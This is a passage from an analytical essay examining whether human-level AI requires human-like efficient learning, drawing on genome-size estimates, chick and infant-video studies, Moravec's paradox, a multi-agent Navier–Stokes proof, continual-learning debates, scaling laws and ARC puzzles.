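Epoch AI's *Moravec’s paradox and its implications* makes this argument but puts the genome at 400 megabytes, which widens the gap. It concludes that genes can specify only things like the brain's architecture, its training algorithm and some basic instincts.

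The estimate implies that the genome can't list an adult's connections individually, so it can't store detailed knowledge the way a trained network does. It could still specify modules. If 1% of the genome described specialised circuits, that would be 7.5 megabytes, or 7,500 bytes for each of a thousand modules. That is about three pages of instructions in plain English, and a short instruction can wire up millions of neurons if it repeats a pattern. The genome evidently does specify some complete circuits. Mice, for example, have one in the brainstem that detects approaching birds, wired directly to another that makes them run away.

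### Whether pretraining corresponds to evolution

If evolution did not store a trained network in the genome, pretraining a language model probably doesn't correspond to evolution. Patel asked Sutskever about two common analogies for pretraining, a person's childhood and billions of years of evolution. Sutskever saw some likeness to both but didn't think pretraining had a true human counterpart. A fifteen-year-old has received only a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply.

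Sutskever also thought that evolution might have an advantage over pretraining, citing a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. This suggested to Sutskever that evolution had built in something like a *value function*, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. He was unsure whether pretraining could supply the same thing.

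Epoch AI rejects the comparison between pretraining and evolution because the genome is so small. Evolution searched for a good way to design and train networks, while pretraining sets the weights of one network. A model's weights also hold far more data than the genome. The largest version of Qwen3 has 235 billion weights, which take up 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 600 times the size of the genome.

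Still, pretraining resembles evolution in one way. It produces a system that can learn in context while its weights stay fixed, much as evolution produced brains that can learn during a lifetime while their genes stay fixed. On this analogy, models look more efficient, because the pretraining text counts as part of their prior rather than their experience. That isn't quite fair either, because pretraining provides not only a way of learning but also an enormous store of facts, which the genome has no room for.

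Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, is more pessimistic. He argues that a species' survival needs shape its intelligence, and that AI would need some equivalent that nobody knows how to provide. Human writing may be a partial equivalent, since the people who wrote it had evolved needs and often wrote about them. Sutskever's patient is a reason to doubt that human writing is enough, because he could still talk well.

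### Newborn chicks and networks in the same room

We can partly test what a learner needs at birth by giving a neural network the same experience as a newborn animal. Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University do this with chicks, which can walk on their first day and can be raised in a chamber where the researchers control everything they see.

Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object and another showed an unfamiliar one. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from all eleven new ranges of angles, even when the new angle changed the image more than swapping the object would have.

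In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine. They recorded what an animal moving around the chamber might see and trained networks on these images without labels. Five versions of a standard image-recognition network scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on the chicks' task, where guessing gives 50%.

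Those networks are designed on the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together. This assumption alone helps a lot, since a 34-layer network scored 76.1% before any training. A ten-layer network started at only 60.1% but reached 88.9% after training. Transformers, a more general type of network, lack this spatial assumption. They learned by treating images seen within the same 300 milliseconds as similar, and they did as well as the chicks or better. Most of them also had trouble with the same viewing angles as the chicks.

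The networks may have needed more training than the chicks, however. Pandey and colleagues estimate that their largest set of 80,000 images corresponds to about four hours of a chick's life. But in an earlier study with the same kind of transformer, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023), the network went through the images 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations. The team estimates that a chick receives about 3 million images in its first week. The researchers also decided how the simulated animal moved, and they usually read out the network's answer with a classifier trained on labelled pictures of both objects. The real chicks had no labels and went to the familiar object because newborn chicks become attached to what they see first. A general learner can therefore learn to recognise an object in very poor surroundings,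 but the chick's tendency to become attached to the object came from evolution.

Another result from the same laboratory is harder for a pure learner to match. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times but still looked for the object behind the screen where it had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. A system that simply fitted its experience would have gone to the other screen. The sample was small, but all eight birds showed the effect.

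The chicks' vision did depend on experience in other ways. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that moved in visible jerks are worse at finding hidden objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with ordinary surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects.

An expectation present at birth may still have been learned. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity move smoothly across the retina, somewhat as objects do. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on simulations of these waves. Early layers became sensitive to edges, while later layers became sensitive to shapes and drew on larger parts of the image, as in newborn animals. Different learning rules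 can produce similar structures, so these results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that brains and transformers learn in common ways. Nor do they show whether the networks had learned that hidden objects persist. But the experiment suggests that a small genome could produce a well-organised visual system by specifying only a source of practice images and a rule for learning from them.

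### Networks trained on a child's recordings

With children, researchers have to use the experience that happens to be available. Most work uses SAYCam, a collection of 472 hours of head-camera video from three children aged roughly six months to two and a half years. Each child wore the camera for about two hours a week.

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on nearly 200 hours of video from one child's perspective, without labels or sound. They then tested the networks' representations on tasks such as classifying objects and places. On average, the best networks scored about 70% as high as a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million varied photographs. An untrained network reached 19%. Training on video from the other two children gave similar results.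 The networks had learned to group dogs, vehicles and food into broad categories, but they relied too much on backgrounds. When completing half-hidden pictures, a related network usually got the colour and rough outline right but couldn't draw plausible legs on a dog.

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) added language in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*. They trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and transcripts of what people said to the child. The network learned to make its representations of a scene and the words spoken at that moment more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. It matched everyday words such as "ball" to the correct one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also apply some words to objects it had never seen. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*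 (2025) extended the method to all three children, using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data. Networks again learned links between words and objects.

These studies make it less likely that children need inborn concepts for everyday categories. The evidence for general learners is weaker on physical events, about which infants do have some expectations. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes video-prediction networks trained on SAYCam and tested on pairs of possible and impossible events. A network passes if its prediction error is larger for the impossible event. The paper concludes that seeing what a child sees may not be enough to learn intuitive physics.

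The networks may have lacked something other than inborn knowledge. They had only a few weeks' worth of waking life, and they could not pick up or drop anything. The recordings also helped them in less obvious ways, because the transcripts had already divided speech into words and the child had chosen where to point the camera. If Byrnes is right, inborn interests guided that choice, so the networks benefited somewhat from the child's steering subsystem without having one themselves.

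Infants' views also shift with age from mostly faces to mostly hands, according to earlier recordings described in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports Sheybani and colleagues' finding that the natural order of infants' experience helps networks learn, which fits Marblestone's idea of a curriculum. The newer BabyView collection contains 863 hours of video from 31 children, so researchers can now test such ideas on a larger group.

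### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

All of these experiments concern seeing, or naming what one sees, whereas Sutskever's argument is about skills that no ancestor needed. In the November 2025 interview, he told Patel that evolution probably explains much of how well people see, hear and move. Our ancestors depended on these abilities for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution could have passed on a small amount of very useful information about them. He thought that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. This makes it less surprising that a teenager can learn to drive in ten hours.

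Mathematics and programming have no such evolutionary history. If people learn these well too, Sutskever argued, they "might have just better machine learning, period". This counts against the idea that people learn so well because they evolved knowledge of particular subjects. It doesn't count against evolution in general, since a better learning algorithm would also have evolved.

The usual reply is that new skills reuse old faculties. In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen argue that reading takes over part of the visual system that originally recognised other things, and that arithmetic builds on a much older sense of quantity. This is why readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small patch of cortex. People have also had centuries to improve notation and teaching, so the mathematics children learn at school is already adapted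 to human minds.

The reply shows that Sutskever's inference is too quick, because a skill can be new and still draw on evolved knowledge. But someone who uses a sense of quantity to learn algebra is applying it in a situation very unlike those it evolved for, and this is the kind of generalisation that needs explaining. Programming also fits poorly with an explanation based on narrow modules. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) found that people reading code mainly used a brain network that is active in many kinds of demanding thought.

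Sutskever's argument therefore counts against the view that evolution gave people only narrow modules. It doesn't show whether Cannell or Byrnes is right, since an old reward for curiosity or for impressing others could drive a general learner to study mathematics. Sutskever may also overstate how well people learn recent skills. Most children can see and walk without lessons, but many still struggle with algebra after years of school. Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and Sutskever answered that people are still better at learning.

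Epoch AI offers some numerical support for the idea that the brain uses better algorithms. It estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. This comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations over a person's first thirty years, or roughly one billion seconds. Leading AI systems use at least this much computing and far more data, so wherever people still do better, the brain's algorithms must be better. The estimate assumes that each firing of a synapse is equivalent to about one simple arithmetic step. Sutskever himself mentioned that neurons may compute more than we think, in which case part of the advantage would lie in the hardware.

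### Moravec's paradox

Evolution's influence should also be visible in which tasks are difficult for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as people can until the 2010s. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that formal reasoning is easy to build into machines, while human-level perception and movement are hard. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has had much longer to improve perception and movement than reasoning.

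Epoch AI does not consider a task's age sufficient on its own, because basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. It therefore adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Communication fails this condition because being good at it is little use when everyone else is bad at it. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while abstract reasoning is too new to meet the first.

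The same reasoning explains why the result seems paradoxical. We tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best people outperform everyone else. Strong selection leaves only small differences between people in skills like walking, so walking looks easy and chess looks hard. Epoch AI turns this into a rough forecasting rule that the wider the gap between the best and the average among people with equal training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task.

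On this basis, it expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing, composing and much of management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. AI has since improved very quickly at mathematics and programming, but robots have not kept up. In November 2025, Sutskever said that training a robot in the real world to learn a new skill as quickly as a person seemed "very out of reach".

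Vision fits this pattern less well. It is hundreds of millions of years older than language and matters enormously for survival, but machines could outline objects in photographs as well as people did before they could hold a fluent conversation. The obvious explanation is that the internet is full of photographs and text but has very few records of what hands feel and how hard muscles pull. Epoch AI allows for this by treating the supply of data as a second factor in its forecasts.

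For most jobs the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because recent skills usually leave written records and ancient ones usually don't. An exception is management, which is new in evolutionary terms but lacks good data. AI should learn to run large organisations fairly soon if evolutionary age matters most, but much later if data matter most. Robotics offers the opposite test, because dexterity is ancient but the missing data can be collected. If present methods make robots dexterous once companies have recorded enough movement, the shortage of data was the main obstacle, and designers had less need to know how evolution solved the problem.

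## Whether human-level AI needs the same ability

The human brain proves that at least one physical system can do everything people do. We can't tell from it how many other designs would work, and premise 3 is a claim about those other designs. Anyone defending the premise has to show why a machine couldn't get the same results by learning slowly, by learning nearly everything in advance, or by trying an enormous number of possibilities.

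### Birds and aircraft

A common argument says that the brain has some important property X, that nobody knows how to build X into a machine, and that evolution took ages to produce it, so advanced AI must be a long way off. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that this is almost no evidence at all. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough. Evolution would still have made our brains small, intricate and efficient. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal, and a longer childhood would give predators more time to eat the learner. We would therefore see an efficient brain whether or not AI needs efficiency:

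P(efficient brain | AI needs efficiency) ≈ P(efficient brain | AI does not need it) ≈ 1

An observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses shouldn't change anyone's view of which is true.

Kokotajlo uses flight as an example. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as how buzzards soar for miles without flapping. Kokotajlo guessed that engines' power-to-weight ratio had mattered most, and then had an assistant collect the figures. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this ratio. He concluded that insight determined who flew first but not the decade in which it happened.

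Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence, which seems right, since it is one case. To show that strong enough engines make cleverness unnecessary, he described a crude craft with rotors, kept upright by a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity wouldn't keep it upright, and said the error had made him take the possibility of missing insights somewhat more seriously.

The usual reply is that birds and aircraft depend on the same principles of lift. The psychologist Tom Griffiths, in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, wants to find the equivalent principles for intelligence by studying people. The forum post *brains planes blimps and algorithms* adds that the Wright brothers did study birds, whose wing shape turned out to matter even though their feathers did not. The post suggests that neural networks are to intelligence what wing shape is to flight. If so, engineers may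 already have borrowed what they most needed from the brain, and the reply gives little support to premise 3.

Every winged aircraft needs lift, but aircraft don't need to be as energy-efficient as birds because they can carry more fuel. The analogy doesn't show whether fast learning is more like lift or more like a bird's energy efficiency. A machine that learns slowly can use more data and computing, so premise 3 is most plausible for tasks where these run out.

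### What our own evolution can show

Some writers are more optimistic, arguing that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, competent engineers should be able to do so too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and point out that human evolution shows one way to produce intelligence, which need not be the only way or the easiest.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is also poor evidence of how difficult it was to produce. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, simple algorithms for intelligence are plentiful and easy to find, and human-level minds evolve on most planets with life. In the second, workable algorithms are so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces them. There is an *observer selection effect* in both cases, because anyone who asks how difficult it was must live on a planet where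 intelligence evolved.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all observers. Both hypotheses then predict your observation with certainty, so that observation favours neither. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Someone who began undecided would then consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

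Despite the selection effect, we can still learn something about how hard some abilities are to evolve. Suppose we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them. Finding it here would make the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first, because our existence didn't depend on echolocation. The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. So did crows, one of which bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. So the steps from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal were probably not extremely hard.

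Shulman and Bostrom also caution that these animals may use algorithms that can't be extended to human level, just as a chess program's methods are little use for anything else. For the final stage of evolution to human intelligence, they use evidence from timing. Statistical models of very improbable evolutionary steps suggest that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

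This bears indirectly on premise 3. It makes sense to copy the design we have if workable designs are extremely rare, but if they are common, engineers have a good chance of finding a different one. The evidence moderately favours the view that they are common, at least up to the intelligence of a crow, but it can't show whether any of the other designs learn slowly.

### A table of every answer

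Either breadth or search might replace efficient learning. A system could learn so much beforehand that few situations are really new to it, or it could try a huge number of possibilities and keep whatever passes a check.

An extreme form of breadth is a table that lists the right answer to every question in a domain. Programmers have built one for chess that gives the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, about 4 × 10¹⁴ in all. A program that uses the table plays these endings perfectly without learning or generalising.

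The table soon becomes impractical beyond that. The full game has more than 10⁴⁴ positions, so a complete table would need at least 10³⁰ times as many entries. Filling in a table also requires knowing the right answers. A computer can find them in chess by working backwards from checkmate, but nobody can do the same for the right treatment of every patient or the right reply to every customer. And if the rules changed how the knight moves, many entries would be wrong, while a human player would adapt within a few games.

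We could try to fix this by having the table list every possible history instead of every question. It would then include an entry for "the knight's move changed this morning, and these three games followed". The philosopher Ned Block described a conversational machine along these lines in 1981. From the outside, such a table would appear to learn. But if each step can go ten ways, a hundred steps give 10¹⁰⁰ histories, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Behaving like a learner therefore does not logically require the ability to learn, but in an open-ended domain that ability is necessary in practice, because the table would be impossibly large.

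Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire competencies in any domain "given sufficient time and information". Even a very slow learner would meet this definition. Learning quickly is necessary only when time or information is limited, as is often the case in the workplace.

A trained network generalises much better than a lookup table because it stores regularities that also apply to cases it hasn't seen. Broader training helps by making new cases more similar to those the network has seen. In Chollet's terms, it lowers the generalisation difficulty. This can work very well without making the system a more efficient learner.

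Search can take too much computation to be practical unless whatever directs it already has good information about where to look. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that re-running the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, while the fastest computer of 2012 reached 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knows how much.

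### Mathematics in 2026

Recent AI work in mathematics combines breadth with guided search. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. AlphaEvolve uses language models to write many candidate programs, keeps the best and varies them. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems and equalled it on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician on the team, said that an expert might have obtained any one result in a few months. His team took a day or two, and its members weren't experts in many of the fields.

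The largest search so far settled one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

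On 1 September, OpenAI gave groups of AI agents several famous problems and had different groups try to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. Nearly a hundred agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about fifty hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and a second model took another 17 hours to turn the proof into a form a computer could check.

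The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or nearly 100 billion words. A person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 1,200 years to say that much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

No mathematician thinks like this, yet the system did something no mathematician had managed. If human-level performance in mathematics means solving hard problems, the premise that it requires human-like efficiency is false. But mathematicians had also searched collectively for decades, and some of what they found was useful here. Scientific American traces the use of an outside force to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who noticed that other mathematicians usually left this term out. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS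 statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof as the work of mathematicians and AI models together.

The search also required generalisation. The proof didn't exist before September, so no model could have memorised it. The agents had to understand one another's new results and build on them within hours, which is a form of in-context learning. They didn't need to be efficient, because search allowed thousands of failed attempts, but each attempt still needed a model that could cope with unfamiliar mathematics.

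Mathematics also suits this method unusually well. The problem stays the same while the agents work on it, everything relevant can be written down, failed attempts do no harm, and software can check the final answer. A company trying to calm an angry client can't test 10,000 approaches and keep the best one, because each failed attempt could make the client angrier.

Even in mathematics, solving problems is only part of the job. Five days before the announcement, Tao (2026), in *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, imagined that a company might solve a problem like this one through a huge hidden search. The field might gain almost nothing from such a solution, because mathematicians also want methods and explanations they can use elsewhere. A system that did all of a mathematician's work would have to provide these too.

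### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends premise 3 with an example from ordinary work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought this missed the point because it isn't worth building one training programme for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. He argues that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build such programmes for them.

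Patel argues that people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and on what they have picked up at work. Because these things differ from worker to worker and from day to day, he concludes that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job. He also sees a tension in AI companies paying to train their models in web browsing and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things for themselves. He accepts that it could still be cheaper to teach common tools once than to have every copy learn them separately, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

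Kokotajlo presents the strongest form of a similar argument, then explains why he doesn't accept it. The argument is that there is plenty of data for call-centre work or driving lorries, but much less for running a corporation or leading an army. A slow learner would make serious mistakes in such a job, and the world would have changed by the time it had enough experience. He suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed the energy efficiency of birds.

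Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, published in early 2026, explains why companies don't simply keep training a model after its release. Learning something new changes a network's weights, which can erase what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies work around this by letting the model look things up in stored notes or by giving it a very long input. Transformer compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

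Such workarounds may be more effective than the comparison suggests. Several models could already take in one to two million tokens at a time. If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day, two million tokens would cover about 75 working days. After that, the model would have to decide what to keep in its notes. In-context learning also weakens Patel's macrophage example. In the family-crest test, GPT 5.4 made fewer errors than most people after reading the same short tutorial. A laboratory could presumably write a similar tutorial for its slides. Knowledge that a worker builds up over months and couldn't easily write down would be a better example for Patel's argument.

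One reader of Patel's post suggested another substitute, which is to pool the experience of many copies of an AI system. Suppose a person learns a task from 100 cases and the AI needs 100,000. If each sees one case a day, the person would need 100 days and a single copy of the AI almost 274 years. But 10,000 copies together would need only ten days, despite learning a thousand times less efficiently than the person. The same reader pointed out that this wouldn't teach anyone to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. It also wouldn't work in a laboratory with only 300 slides.

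Patel's argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the one he makes. Some work does require learning from little experience, because the experience is scarce, local or hard to obtain, but it doesn't follow that every job does, or that the learning has to happen in the weights. An AI system can also matter without doing whole jobs. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Transformer, expects models to transform the world even if they never learn continually. This view is compatible with premise 3, because a system could transform the world without matching people at everything.

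In June 2026, Steven Byrnes, who proposed the learning and steering subsystems, used chess engines to explain why steady progress needn't close such gaps. The 2026 version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. But on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, every version would be stuck at 50%. Byrnes thinks language models may likewise keep improving at some things while always being bad at others that matter a great deal.

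This is a good answer to anyone who treats the Navier–Stokes proof as a sign that AI will soon do everything else. But it gives no independent reason to think language models have a permanent gap, and Byrnes says he has never published his full case for one. Unlike a chess engine, which can't even receive a question about sport, a language model can accept almost any task someone can describe. Premise 4 covers whether more training would fill the remaining gaps.

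### Whether people are general learners

All of this assumes that people set a high standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They accept that people adapt remarkably well, but only within the range of tasks that mattered in our evolution. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can play far better and writing a program to do so isn't especially difficult.

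Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

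The reply is sound, but its example concerns how well Carlsen plays, not how quickly he learned. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Carlsen is weaker than the best programs but seems to have learned from far fewer games, although he also had books, teachers and computer analysis. Sutskever's point about mathematics and programming also applies to chess, which people can learn even though their ancestors never needed it.

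The paper weakens one argument for premise 3, because if human intelligence is a specialised collection of abilities, we can't assume that every capable machine must share them. But Goldfeder and colleagues still treat fast learning as the goal. They reject people as the standard for it, but want to measure AI by how quickly it acquires new skills. One of them, Yann LeCun, also co-wrote the paper in which Dupoux and colleagues complain that AI systems don't learn.

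### A verdict for each reading

If human-level AI means *learning any skill as efficiently as a person*, premise 3 is true by definition. We therefore can't use it to infer what a machine that fails the definition will be unable to do. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that such a machine could do a great deal.

If human-level AI means doing *all* cognitive work, a modest version of the premise is probably true. Some of this work involves handling unfamiliar situations from a few examples, and a system that couldn't do that at all would fail. There is much less reason to think the system must match human efficiency, because broad training, long inputs, notes and pooled experience can each make up for part of the difference. To test this, a company could put an AI system in an ordinary job without training it for that employer, and compare it with a new human colleague after six months. The premise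 looks considerably weaker if human-level AI means doing only *most* cognitive work.

If human-level AI means *performing all human tasks*, the case for needing brain-like generalisation is stronger. Physical work leaves fewer written records, and failed attempts can break things or hurt people, so robots have less opportunity to make up for inefficient learning with more practice. A strict list of human tasks would also include learning Frostbite in twenty minutes, or learning the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as a person. Fast learning would then be one of the required tasks, so this reading partly turns into the first.

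These verdicts concern what a machine can do. Under all three readings, none of the evidence shows that it must also use the brain's methods, although copying the brain might still be the quickest route.

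## Whether scaling alone can produce it

If human-level AI needs at least some of people's ability to generalise, developers might still produce that ability by doing more of what they already do. Premise 4 is that "scaling alone" cannot produce it, but that phrase can mean two things. In the *narrow version*, developers enlarge only pretraining, with bigger models and more data. In the *wide version*, they also enlarge reinforcement learning, with more tasks and more practice on each, and let the finished model use more computation per answer, usually by reasoning at length before it replies. Neither version includes a new kind of learning algorithm. Someone who says scaling has stalled and someone who says it is working can both be right if the first means the narrow version and the second means the wide one.

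### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for scaling in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods that used far more computing later did better. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton concluded that researchers should focus on search and learning, because both keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

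The bitter lesson counts against building what people know into AI, but AI could still copy how people learn. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can". He also doubts that language models are the right application of his lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel that they imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that they have no goal by which to tell a good action from a bad one. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. His objection applies mostly to the narrow version, because reinforcement learning does give a model goals and consequences, although only until training ends.

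Scaling laws put numbers on the case for larger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their errors:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the other two terms come to 0.08 and 0.16. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computing and lowers these terms to 0.04 and 0.09, which removes about half of the avoidable error.

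This steady, predictable progress explains why companies were willing to spend so much on pretraining. But L measures error on text that resembles the training text, so we can't use it to predict how many moves a model will need in a game it has never seen.

### Learning to learn from varied data

Defenders of scaling usually argue that better prediction leads to faster learning because varied training teaches a model to learn in context. A novel introduces new characters, and a technical manual defines its own abbreviations. Even a model that had memorised every earlier document would predict these passages badly unless it could learn new names and meanings from the text. Training rewards whatever reduces prediction error, so it should favour a general ability to learn from the input.

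Experiments with small networks support this. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on Omniglot, the handwritten characters that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had used to test people. The networks could learn new characters from their input if, in the training data, each character tended to appear several times close together and there were a great many characters, most of them rare. With few characters, the networks stored the labels in their weights instead. Text has both features, because a rare name usually occurs many times in one document and hardly ever in others. In the same year, Louis Kirsch and colleagues found that a transformer memorised its training tasks if there were only a few, but with enough different tasks it learned how to learn and could then handle kinds of image it had never seen.

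In these cases an ordinary training method produced the second learning algorithm inside the network, without anyone designing it. This matters for premise 4, because people who think AI needs a better way of learning usually assume that researchers will have to invent one. If varied training can produce it, developers might get it without changing their training method.

Small networks on simple tasks can't show how far this goes. In 2020, OpenAI found that GPT-3 could do many new tasks from a few examples in its input, and that larger models benefited more from the examples than smaller ones did. It was unclear whether GPT-3 was learning these tasks or only recognising ones from its training data.

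### Three objections

One objection is that the data will run out. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3's training data was already about an eighth of that size. If Hoffmann's formula still holds at this scale, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have an avoidable error of at least 0.04, however many weights it had. That error is small, but the text also leaves out much of what people know how to do, which is a more serious problem. The wide version is less vulnerable, since a model that practises on mathematical problems produces its own data.

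Another objection is that a model's weights stay fixed after release. More training before release can't change that, but it can make the model better at using notes and long inputs instead.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation raises an objection to the wide version itself. It argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model already knows a lot about it and there is an exact way to check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. People can reason about a subject that is new to them. If a model's reasoning works only in subjects its training covered, more reinforcement learning will add subjects one at a time without making the model a better learner.

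Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls this outcome "broader narrow intelligence". He objects that a scaled model keeps the same structure whatever the problem is, so a large transformer doesn't turn into a decision tree when one would work better. But a model that can program can write a decision tree and run it, so its fixed structure limits it less than Kriuk suggests.

If these objections are right, scaled-up models will do badly at tasks unlike anything in their training. Chollet designed the ARC tests to check this.

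### Puzzles made of coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, is a set of small puzzles. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every row has one grey cell, and its position determines what colour the whole row becomes. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

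Scaling pretraining alone did very badly on these puzzles. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020 and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although pretraining had grown enormously in between. Even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly without a reasoning stage, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

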